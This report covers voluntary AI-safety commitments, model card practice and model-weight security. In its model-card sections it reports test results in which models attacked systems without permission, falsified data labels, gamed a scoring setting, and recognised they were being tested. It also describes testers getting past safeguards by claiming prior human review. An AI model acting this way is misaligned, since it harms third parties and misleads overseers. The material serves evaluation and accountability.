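# Voluntary practices of AI developers: model cards, internal security, staff vetting and safety research funding

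## What developers have been asked to do

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Training produces a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company's permission. Developers commonly publish a model card with a major release, describing the model's intended uses, test results and limits. A system card is longer and also covers safeguards, tests for dangerous capabilities and the product around the model. Many developers also have a safety framework, a written policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them.

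Since 2023, governments have pressed AI developers to publish documentation for their models, protect model weights from theft, vet staff with access to them, and fund safety research. Most of these requests are not legally binding. They overlap heavily, and later texts often copy the wording of earlier ones, but they differ a good deal in how precisely they describe each practice and in which companies agreed to them.

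### Degrees of obligation

A company may adopt a practice without being asked. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before the White House obtained its first promises on the subject. A company that adopts a practice this way can also drop it without having to explain why.

When a company makes a public promise to a government, its exact words go on record. Journalists, researchers and officials can then compare the company's conduct with those words, and a company that falls short damages its reputation. Breaking the promise does not itself lead to a fine. Most of the texts below are promises of this kind.

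Some codes of practice are more closely tied to law. The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives those companies one way to show that they meet them. Signing the code is optional, but a company that declines must still meet the duties and show compliance in another way.

A statute such as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act binds every company above its threshold, whether or not the company agreed, and penalizes non-compliance.

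Governments have often treated voluntary commitments as a step toward binding law. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) describes that year's commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The companies said they intended to keep the commitments in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

### The White House commitments of July and September 2023

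Seven companies made those commitments on 21 July 2023. The law firm Akin Gump, in *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023), listed them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to:

1. red-team their models, which means attacking them deliberately to find dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, using both their own staff and outsiders;
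2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards for unreleased model weights;
4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
5. give users a way to recognise AI-generated audio and visual content;
6. report publicly on what their models can do, where they fail and which uses suit them;
7. prioritise research on societal risks;
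8. build AI systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the White House text lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. They therefore covered no model already on the market. The word "current" is ambiguous, which makes compliance hard to check later. If it means the frontier as of July 2023, nearly every flagship model since then is covered. But if the frontier moves with the industry, a developer whose models are always slightly less powerful than the leader's would never have to produce a report.

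On 12 September 2023 eight more companies joined: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Unlike the July text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* for these companies covers models more powerful than the company's own most advanced model, even if a competitor already has a better one. It also adds some qualifications, for example that companies will attend to the listed dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The passages on model weights, public reports and societal-risk research are the same as in July.

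The administration's announcement, as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Private Sector Helps Lead the Way*, called weights "the most essential part of an AI system", and the passage on protecting them is fairly concrete. Companies undertook to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, limit access to people whose job requires it, run a "robust insider threat detection program" and store and handle the weights in an appropriately secure environment. The insider programme should match the protection the company already gives its most valuable trade secrets. That is a sensible starting point, but a company that guards its secrets poorly could meet it while guarding its weights just as poorly. The text also doesn't specify an outside security standard or the types of attacker the defences should stop.

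The companies promised a report for every significant new public release within scope. Each report should cover the safety evaluations the company ran, the weaknesses that make the model unsuitable for some uses, the model's effects on societal problems such as bias, and what red-teamers found when they attacked it. A company may withhold dangerous-capability results that would be irresponsible to disclose, and it need not report on models it uses only internally, because they are not public releases. The text sets no deadline, so a report that appears weeks after the model does not clearly break the promise.

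The commitments on research are the most loosely worded. Companies "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams and to advancing AI safety research, privacy and the protection of children. They also agreed, under the red-teaming commitment, to advance research on interpretability (working out how a model reaches its decisions) and on robustness against misuse. Neither passage specifies a sum of money or a share of staff or computing power, and it is hard to see what evidence would show that a company had failed to "prioritize" this work.

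### The UK's catalogue and the G7 code, October 2023

Before hosting the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government asked frontier companies to publish their safety policies. On 27 October it released *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to what such policies might contain. No company signed the guide. The government described it as "a potential menu" and said that it was not mandating any particular combination of policies.

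The menu has nine processes, six of which follow what companies had accepted in July. Another is responsible capability scaling, under which a company sets risk thresholds in advance, decides which precautions each threshold requires, and prepares to pause if the precautions are not ready. The other two are monitoring for misuse and checking training data.

The guide could go into much more detail than the American text because nobody had to sign it. On documentation, it describes how a company could tell government about its planned computing power, data and predicted dangerous capabilities before training begins, send updates during training, and give a fuller account at deployment, with a redacted version for the public. A public model card would therefore contain only part of what the company reports. The guide also suggests that companies describe how they tested, including the time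 spent, the testers' expertise and independence, and how much access they had.

The UK government's advice is also the only text discussed here that explicitly includes staff screening. It advised companies to screen everyone with access to organisational assets, including temporary and contract workers, at a level based on a risk assessment of the person's role. It also recommended board-level responsibility for security, clear procedures for reporting concerns, and monitoring throughout a person's career. Companies could meet the American commitment to detect insider threats with access logs and alerts alone, without screening people before giving them access.

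The G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, issued a code three days later, on 30 October (European Commission, *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems*, 2023). The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* contains eleven voluntary actions. Companies, universities, public bodies and civil society groups can endorse it, but it has no list of endorsers.

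Much of the G7 code repeats the wording of the White House commitments, including the comparison with trade secrets. Action 3 covers transparency reports for all new significant releases and adds that organisations should keep them up to date. Action 6 extends security to algorithms, servers and datasets, adds physical security, and calls for a process to manage vulnerabilities and regular reviews of the defences. Action 8 adds a mention of investment, in "conducting, collaborating on and investing in research", but again specifies no amount. The G7 governments also undertook to develop proposals for monitoring tools to help organisations "stay accountable", a matter the White House commitments did not address.

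### The Seoul commitments and testing by CAISI

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The copy in AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, lists sixteen organisations (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Nine are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the update log of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

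One paragraph briefly reaffirms all eight White House commitments. The new element is that each company promised to publish a safety framework, focused on severe risks, by the next AI summit, which France held in February 2025. This is the only promise in the series with a deadline, and an outsider can check it by looking for the document.

Under its framework, each company also commits to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how it chose them, and monitor how close its models come to them. It must describe the precautions that will keep risk below the thresholds, including "robust security controls for unreleased model weights". If no precaution would suffice, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is much stronger than any commitment from 2023, but each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments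 only "as appropriate", and can change its approach as long as it publishes its reasons.

Companies also promised to be open about how they do all this, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They should still share what they withhold from the public with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

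In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration later renamed it. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), in the trade publication SecureWorld. Anthropic and OpenAI had recently renegotiated their existing agreements. SecureWorld described these five companies as every major American frontier developer, although they do not include Meta.

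CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then. Developers sometimes hand over versions with weakened safeguards so that testers can see the model's underlying capabilities. In earlier work on an Anthropic model, testers found that they could get past its safety mechanisms by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request or by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic then fixed both weaknesses. The arrangement can therefore lead to changes in a product, but it gives the public much less, because the agreements, as SecureWorld describes them, cover access for government testers and do not mention publication. CAISI also lacks permanent legal standing, so the arrangement depends on the goodwill of the companies and the administration in office.

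### The two texts of late 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six company leaders signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which the White House also calls its "Accord on Super Intelligence". The six were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia, according to an agency report in The Tribune, *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. Amazon and Microsoft, which had made both the White House and the Seoul commitments, are not on the list.

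Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that problems get fixed;
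3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The accord deals more with corporate governance than the earlier texts did. It adds a promise that an outside auditor will check the company's controls, whereas the 2023 commitments had outsiders test models but left the company to judge its own procedures. The auditor reports to the board, and the accord does not require anyone to publish the findings. It also does not cover protecting weights from theft, staff vetting or research funding. The cybersecurity in its first layer concerns what the model might do to other people's systems.

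The accord contains no deadline or sanction in either The Tribune's transcription or the slightly different one in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). It also sets up no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out; the companies will meet regularly to work out standards. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the administration announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

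The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private policy discussions, published the Dumfries House Principles on 4 December 2026. It had run the talks that followed a September meeting between King Charles and AI leaders in Scotland. News reports describe the companies' role differently. LBC, in *King warns 'little time to lose' to protect humanity from AI threats*, reported that leading technology firms "agreed" the principles. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) used the weaker "developed with". Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, used "agreed" in the headline but reported that the principles carry no list of signatories.

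The Ditchley Foundation's announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), describes the people at the launch as "those who have contributed to the development of the Principles". They included participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. The announcement does not mention any company signing the principles or making a commitment. In it, George Osborne of OpenAI says the company welcomes the principles, which falls well short of adopting them. An assessor should therefore treat the principles as a statement that company staff helped to write, and should not score a company for breaking them as if it had promised to follow them.

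The ten principles would be hard to score. The ones LBC quoted include "AI should be safe, honest, and transparent by design". According to the Ditchley Foundation, the principles also call for prudence at the frontier and human accountability, and do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system.

### The texts compared

In the table, "specific" means the text describes a step or document whose existence someone could in principle check, and "general" means it states little more than the aim.

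| Text | Model documentation | Security of weights | Staff vetting | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July and September 2023 | Specific | Specific | General: insider threat detection, no screening | General |
| UK "Emerging processes", October 2023 (no signatories) | Specific | Specific | Specific: screening by role | Specific: outside collaboration and publication |
| G7 code, October 2023 | Specific | Specific | General: insider threat detection, no screening | General |
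| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Specific for safety frameworks, general for model reports | General | General: "insider threat safeguards" | General |
| CAISI agreements, as reported in May 2026 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 (no signatories) | General: transparency "by design" | Absent from Ditchley's summary | Absent from Ditchley's summary | Absent from Ditchley's summary |

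The table understates CAISI and the Joint Commitment because both deal with outside scrutiny, which helps in judging the four practices but is not one of them. Even so, the vetting column has little in it, since only the UK guide calls for staff screening, and no company signed it.

### Why governments ask for each practice

The case for documentation rests on what the UK government called a "large information asymmetry" between those who develop frontier systems and those who oversee or use them. The government compared model reports to the leaflets that come with medicines. Customers and regulators cannot see a company's test results, or know which tests it decided not to run, unless the company tells them. But a detailed account of how testers drew out a dangerous capability could help someone else do the same, so nearly all the reporting commitments allow redaction.

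Weights need protection from theft because a company can refuse requests, block accounts and correct faults only when the model runs on its own servers. It cannot recall a stolen copy, and the thief may be able to remove the safeguards or, if the theft happens early enough, get the model before the company has added any.

Vetting addresses a risk that ordinary cybersecurity does not. Researchers and engineers need access to do their jobs, so defences against outsiders do not stop an employee who decides to sell the weights or comes under pressure from a foreign state. The UK government warned that recruiting insiders is "an attractive option for threat actors".

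The British argument for asking frontier companies to do safety research was that they have the computing power, data, staff and technical knowledge it requires, and that outsiders often cannot study the most advanced models without their help. Another reason to ask is that a company left to itself will tend to spend less on such research than the public would want, because others receive much of the benefit. Suppose a new safety test costs a company $10 million to develop and saves it $6 million in accidents, while saving competitors and the public a further $30 million. The test is worth developing, but the company loses $4 million on it. The shortfall in spending is probably largest for findings that competitors can use freely once they are published.

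## Writing and checking a model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea of a model card. It proposed that anyone releasing a trained model should publish a record of one or two pages with it. At the time, face-recognition and comment-moderation systems were failing on some groups of people, and the faults were found only after customers had started using the systems. Model cards were meant to let buyers, regulators and the people affected see such faults beforehand.

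### The nine original sections

| Section | What it was for |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, when, which version, what type, and where to send questions |
| Intended use | The main uses and users, and the uses that are out of scope |
| Factors | The groups of people, instruments (such as cameras) and conditions (such as lighting) that may affect performance |
| Metrics | Which measures the developer chose and why, and how it estimated their uncertainty |
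| Evaluation data | The test datasets and the reasons for choosing them |
| Training data | The same for training data, or at least its broad make-up where the data are confidential |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor, alone and in combination |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks to life or health, and steps to reduce them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the testing and advice to users |

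The main part of the proposal was the breakdown of results by group. In a sample card for a smile detector, Mitchell and colleagues gave error rates by age and sex with 95% confidence intervals. When the detector labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong far more often for older men than for other groups, which an overall accuracy figure would have hidden. A second sample card compared two versions of a classifier for toxic comments. Version 1 did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better, so a card written for the old version would have misled users of the new one.

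The paper also concedes that a card's quality depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. It says that a standard format is unlikely to prevent misleading cards soon, and recommends outside audits as well.

### What system cards added

People can ask a general-purpose model, unlike a single-purpose smile detector, to do almost anything, including things its developer forbids, and the model may act for hours without supervision. System cards therefore include extra material, which now also covers how the model behaves when it works alone. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 opens with the results of tests under the company's own safety framework. Anthropic argues there that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. A reader checking this reasoning must also read the Fable 5 card.

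OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) has at least 78 figures and includes chapters on internal use, robustness, health advice, factual errors, alignment and dangerous capabilities. But it has little of the breakdown by group that Mitchell and colleagues wanted. It mostly sorts results by type of harm, with separate scores for users under 18.

Developers also choose how long to make a card. In *GPT 5.5*, published soon after the model of that name, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these documents, called OpenAI's card "stingy" compared with Anthropic's much longer ones. But most people will read only a summary of a very long card. On the day it released Astra, OpenAI also published a *Safety overview* (2026) with the seven points that open the full card. In the card, the point on alignment ends with a sentence referring readers to the limits of the tests, including the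 model's awareness of being tested. The overview lacks that sentence, so its readers learn that Astra received "roughly half as many flags" for serious misbehaviour without that qualification.

### Fixing the version and its uses

A developer writing a model card first decides which version of the model it will describe. Developers save many checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different stages of training, and may sell the final one with several sets of safeguards. Test results from the released version apply directly to what customers use, but that version may exist for only a few days before release, and outside testers need longer. Testing an earlier checkpoint gives them more time, but later training may change what the model can do or refuses to do.

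Developers also have good reason to test a "helpful-only" model, which does not refuse dangerous requests and which no customer will get, because it gives a better idea of what a thief could do with stolen weights. The best course is to test several versions and label every result with the version tested. According to OpenAI, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, had access to two unsafeguarded checkpoints of Astra and two safeguarded configurations. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had a "near-final, representative version". OpenAI judged that version to be representative, and rerunning a few of Apollo's tests on the shipped model would have shown whether it was.

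Tests need version numbers as well. The main text of the Astra card reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round a blocked command in 5% of runs. After updating the test, OpenAI added an appendix on 22 September that gives 7.3% for the same model. OpenAI also warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions of those models than the ones it launched.

The developer then states what the model is for and which uses are out of scope. Mitchell and colleagues took the idea of listing out-of-scope uses from warning labels on food and toys, and one of their examples was "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens". Nobody can list every out-of-scope use of a general-purpose model. A long list may do more to protect the company in court than to guide customers, but a short one leaves them unsure which uses are excluded. The developer can help by stating, for each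 exclusion, whether it blocks the use or only advises against it.

A model's test results can vary greatly with its safeguard settings. With its standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a working demonstration of a software attack, compared with 92% under the settings that OpenAI gives to vetted security staff. A card that gave only one of these figures would mislead readers concerned with the other settings.

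### Designing the tests

A developer should decide what score would count as alarming before it sees the results. For one laboratory troubleshooting test, OpenAI set this threshold at the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. It found setting a threshold harder for tests of designing new biological agents, where it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

A model's refusals can lower its test score enough to reverse the conclusion about what it can do. Astra scored 63% on 60 multiple-choice questions about the hands-on knowledge needed to make biological weapons, below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning. But the model had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers to get a cautious upper limit, the score rose to 90%.

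A developer also has to choose between public and private tests. Outsiders can rerun a public test, but the answers may have been in the model's training data. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. OpenAI suspects the score is inflated, because in one task the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI then built its own version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Results on this version are better evidence of skill, but outsiders can't rerun it.

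Someone also has to read the transcripts. OpenAI retired a test of protein design after finding that some versions of the model had used the words "single_true" in the name of a setting to work out how many answers were correct.

### Reporting counts and uncertainty

Suppose a developer gives a model 50 attempts at a dangerous task and it fails every time. If the true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

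*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 50 attempts this gives 5.8%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation. Some statisticians prefer a two-sided 95% interval, which would reach 7.1%.

| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound on the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 20,000 | 0.015% |

A report of "no successes" therefore means little without the number of attempts. At a true rate of 5.8%, someone who tried a dozen times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. The formula also assumes that each attempt is an independent sample. Fifty attempts at one task provide evidence only about that task, and ten attempts at each of five tasks are less informative than one attempt at each of fifty. The bound also doesn't cover an attacker with better tools than the testers had.

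Apollo's tests of Astra, as OpenAI reports them, show why the number of runs matters. In a simulated research job, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. A test with 50 runs would have had about a 92% chance of missing this behavior. When the prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Apollo found no false labels in 20,000 runs, which puts the upper bound on the falsification rate in that setting at 0.015%.

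### Describing safeguards and hazardous tests

A model card should report test results with the safeguards off, which show what the model can do, and with them on, which show what a customer is likely to get. It should also report how often the model refuses harmless requests, since a model can score perfectly on safety by refusing everything. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse fell from 98.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 97.8% for Astra. SecureBio, using different requests, found a larger drop, from 99% to 95.3%.

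It is harder to decide how much to publish about a dangerous test. Nearly all the commitments let a company redact details that could help someone do harm, but other scientists need a full description to find mistakes in the test and judge whether the score means anything. OpenAI reports that Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and built working attacks on both, but it withholds the product names and methods because people may still be using unpatched copies. Withholding these details seems right while the flaws remain open, but there is less reason for it once the makers have fixed them. A developer can make up for some of the missing information by setting an end date for the restriction and publishing the details then.

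Other material may stay secret indefinitely. OpenAI showed its detailed biological threat scenarios only to selected outsiders, and the card's chapter on safeguards summarizes a longer internal report. Anthropic's card of 1 September 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, refers readers to a risk report that the company published with redactions. In such cases, it helps if the company says who read the full version and what they concluded.

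### Letting outsiders test

Outside testers sometimes find what the company's own tests missed. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents attacked the model-hosting site Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then built a test with very hard hacking problems and a tempting shortcut through systems the model had no permission to attack. The model tested, Astra, never took the shortcut.

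The UK AI Security Institute built a different test in which the internet seemed to be open by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. The test was a simulation, and the model often produced text questioning whether its surroundings were real, so the institute is unsure how far the result applies outside simulation. Still, OpenAI's test alone would have given readers too favourable a picture of Astra.

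Early access takes up the developer's time and carries some risk of leaks, so it is tempting to keep it short. Apollo had three days with Astra, but only two days of fast access to a version whose written reasoning it could read. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed these limits in the card. It would also help if testers published their findings under their own names, because readers of the card cannot tell what the developer left out.

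### Covering models used only inside the company

The White House commitments of 2023 did not include reporting on models that a company keeps to itself. There is still a good case for writing these reports. Staff often use a model before customers do, the model may have access to the company's own code and computers, and a thief or a misbehaving agent can do damage before launch. But competitors can learn from a public report what is coming, and intruders can use a detailed account of internal defences.

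The Astra card has a short chapter on internal use. OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of the model, monitored every run in which the model could use tools, and required it to pass an alignment test before staff could use it widely. The company paused work that did not meet the new rules. But the chapter came out with the product, after internal use had begun. To inform anyone about the risks of internal use, a report has to appear when that use starts. A confidential report to an auditor or a government may be the practical way to do this.

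### Publishing and updating

The publication date is the easiest thing for an outsider to check. In *Path to Astra*, published shortly before the launch, OpenAI promised that details of its tests would appear in the system card at launch, and they did. People who decide in the first week whether to use a model need the card then, though a developer may prefer to wait until every figure is final. California's transparency law now also requires a report no later than deployment.

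Early publication leads to mistakes, so the card needs a dated list of changes. OpenAI revised Astra's health scores on 22 September, 19 days after release, because it had set up the tests wrongly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 has a more serious correction. The company had stated that it trained the model only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark, when it had also trained on examples from the public test set. Anthropic replaced the public test scores charted in the card's first version with scores from a separate set that it had not used in training.

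Small edits can also matter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 originally restated an earlier company promise as covering "all future models" above a certain capability. Anthropic later changed this to "all future frontier models" to match the promise's original wording. The card's change log records this edit and shows that the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 came out on 10 February, at least four days after the card. Without the log, an assessor would need archived copies to learn this.

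### Checking the GPT-6 Astra card field by field

An assessor can go through a card and ask of each field what would expose a false statement.

| Field | What OpenAI published | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Version and date | Name, date and change log; checkpoints described in words | Dates and edits, from archived copies |
| Uses | No list of intended uses; limits appear under policies and access programmes | Whether the product refuses an excluded request |
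| Training data | One sentence on "diverse datasets" and filtering, and a paragraph on training to reason | Almost nothing |
| Public tests | Scores, sometimes with the scoring rules | Health tests by rerunning them; attack tests only with safeguards removed |
| Private tests | Descriptions, warning levels and scores | Only whether the numbers agree with one another |
| Simulated work inside OpenAI | Number of tasks and of serious flags, with four examples | The arithmetic, but not the tasks or the labels |
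| Outside tests | Results from named bodies, and from four unnamed firms that tried to defeat the safeguards | The named bodies' results, by asking them |
| Safeguards | Summary of an internal report | Refusals, but not the monitoring behind them |
| Internal use | Account of the new controls | Nothing without an audit |

Readers can check some results themselves, for example the health scores. On the test for clinicians, OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra scored 68.2 with an average answer of 3,185 characters, so the deduction is 3.5 points and the adjusted score is 64.7, which matches the card. This check catches calculation errors, but it wouldn't have caught the faulty set-up that led OpenAI to revise the scores. Someone would have had to rerun the test to find that.

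The claim that Astra misbehaves about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to judge. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents, had both models redo the last step of each task in simulation, and used an automated monitor to flag misconduct. The monitor gave Astra 34 flags at the serious level and GPT-5.6 Sol 73. If the two models were equally prone to misconduct, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

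The flags may not measure the right thing. They come from OpenAI's own monitor, and another model simulated the tools' responses. A judge model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing. The total number of flags fell, but flags for searching for passwords and similar credentials rose. On balance, the comparison is decent evidence that Astra behaves better than its predecessor within OpenAI, though OpenAI warns against reading it as a direct measure of safety elsewhere.

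### How cards go wrong

Developers publish some model cards late and others not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published its model card on 16 April, about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental, but people outside the company were already using the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. This argument has some merit, since a weaker model adds little new danger, but customers who built products on GPT-4.1 still had no system card describing how it behaved. The case also shows how much a company gains from the vagueness of the word "frontier" in the 2023 promises.

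A more recent gap is that a card may not cover every version of a model. OpenAI's 2026 card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover the more powerful GPT-5.4 Pro. With GPT-5, the company had argued that the Pro version was the same model using more computing power in parallel, so safety results for the ordinary version were a good guide. That is plausible for how readily a model refuses requests, but much less so for dangerous capabilities, because extra computing power may lift a model over a threshold. An assessor should therefore note when outsiders first got access to each version, when its card appeared, and which versions the card covers.

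Other cards report results without describing enough of the method. In the Astra card's text on the tempting shortcut, OpenAI reports no attacks by the model but does not give the number of runs. It says Astra solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of cases. If that is a simple share of runs, there were at least 75 runs, which puts the 95% upper bound on the attack rate at 3.9% or lower. Readers shouldn't have to infer this. Elsewhere OpenAI writes that GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate is ten times Astra's, but gives the two rates only in a chart.

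The most troublesome problem is that models increasingly recognise tests. Apollo found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting, and in 50.6% at the highest setting. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, or worse if it treats the situation as a game with no real victims.

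Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from real work, as OpenAI did with its coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these tasks, far less often than in Apollo's tests. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model wrote that it suspected a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is reassuring, but the exclusion can't account for suspicions the models didn't write down. A card should at least give the rate of test awareness beside each result it may have affected.

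### Card quality outside the frontier companies

Most published models come from small teams and individuals, many of whom share them on Hugging Face. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) examined 74,970 model repositories there and found that 32,111 of them, or 42.8%, had a model card. Those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Many sections of the cards were empty.

The download figure does not show that cards attract users, since developers have more reason to document a popular model. To test whether cards do attract users, Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for popular models that had little or no documentation, and found a "moderate effect" on downloads. That gives a developer some commercial reason to write a card, but a download does not show that anyone read the card or used the model more carefully because of it.

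*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) covers the contents of 100 Hugging Face model cards. More than 90% described the model's architecture, evaluation measures and computing requirements. Only about 60% mentioned out-of-scope uses, and about 20% discussed interpretability. Developers seem more likely to include information they already have from building the model than information that would take extra thought or testing.

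Counts of this kind depend on the checklist. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) notes that three earlier studies of card content had not compared the cards with published guidelines on AI ethics, so they could miss topics that the guidelines call for but card writers never consider. Its own comparison used ten cards, too few to estimate how common any gap is. Five were drawn at random from those the earlier studies had praised, and five from the models then trending on Hugging Face. Checklists for model cards, like those for whole companies such as the Foundation Model Transparency Index, also give credit for a filled-in field whether or not its contents are true.

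## Protecting model weights and internal systems

Stealing a model's weights saves the thief nearly the whole cost of making the model. Most later work on preventing such theft builds on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024). It cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

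Training methods are also valuable, and in some ways harder to guard than weights, because a new technique may fit on one page and many engineers have to know it. A frontier model's weights fill a terabyte or more, and few people need to read them directly. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published in July 2026, notes that someone can give away knowledge of training methods in a brief conversation or by leaving a screen in view. It lists 44 ways to steal such knowledge and proposes a separate set of five security levels.

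A developer also has to protect its internal systems, such as training code, servers and staff accounts. An intruder who controls these may be able to reach the weights, or may sabotage a model instead of stealing it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adds a model's input data and its answers to the list of things to protect. An attacker could poison the data or use the answers to train an imitation.

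### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the resources behind an operation, and defines a security level for each.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main controls | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers attacking at random | Access lists and logs, multifactor login, basic encryption, prompt software updates | None specified |
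| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, hardware login keys, managed encryption keys, an outside attempt to break in | None specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | A few central stores, software that makes copying hard, two-person approval, an elite attack team | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Physically separate storage, data limits built into hardware, encryption during computation, about 100 security staff | 4 |
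| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network or tamper-proof devices, supervised access for everyone, strict limits on suppliers | 8 |

Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it. An independent layer is a defence that should hold even if every other defence has failed. The number of independent layers rises at higher levels because state agencies hold stocks of zero-days, which are software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about, and can expect to get through some layers.

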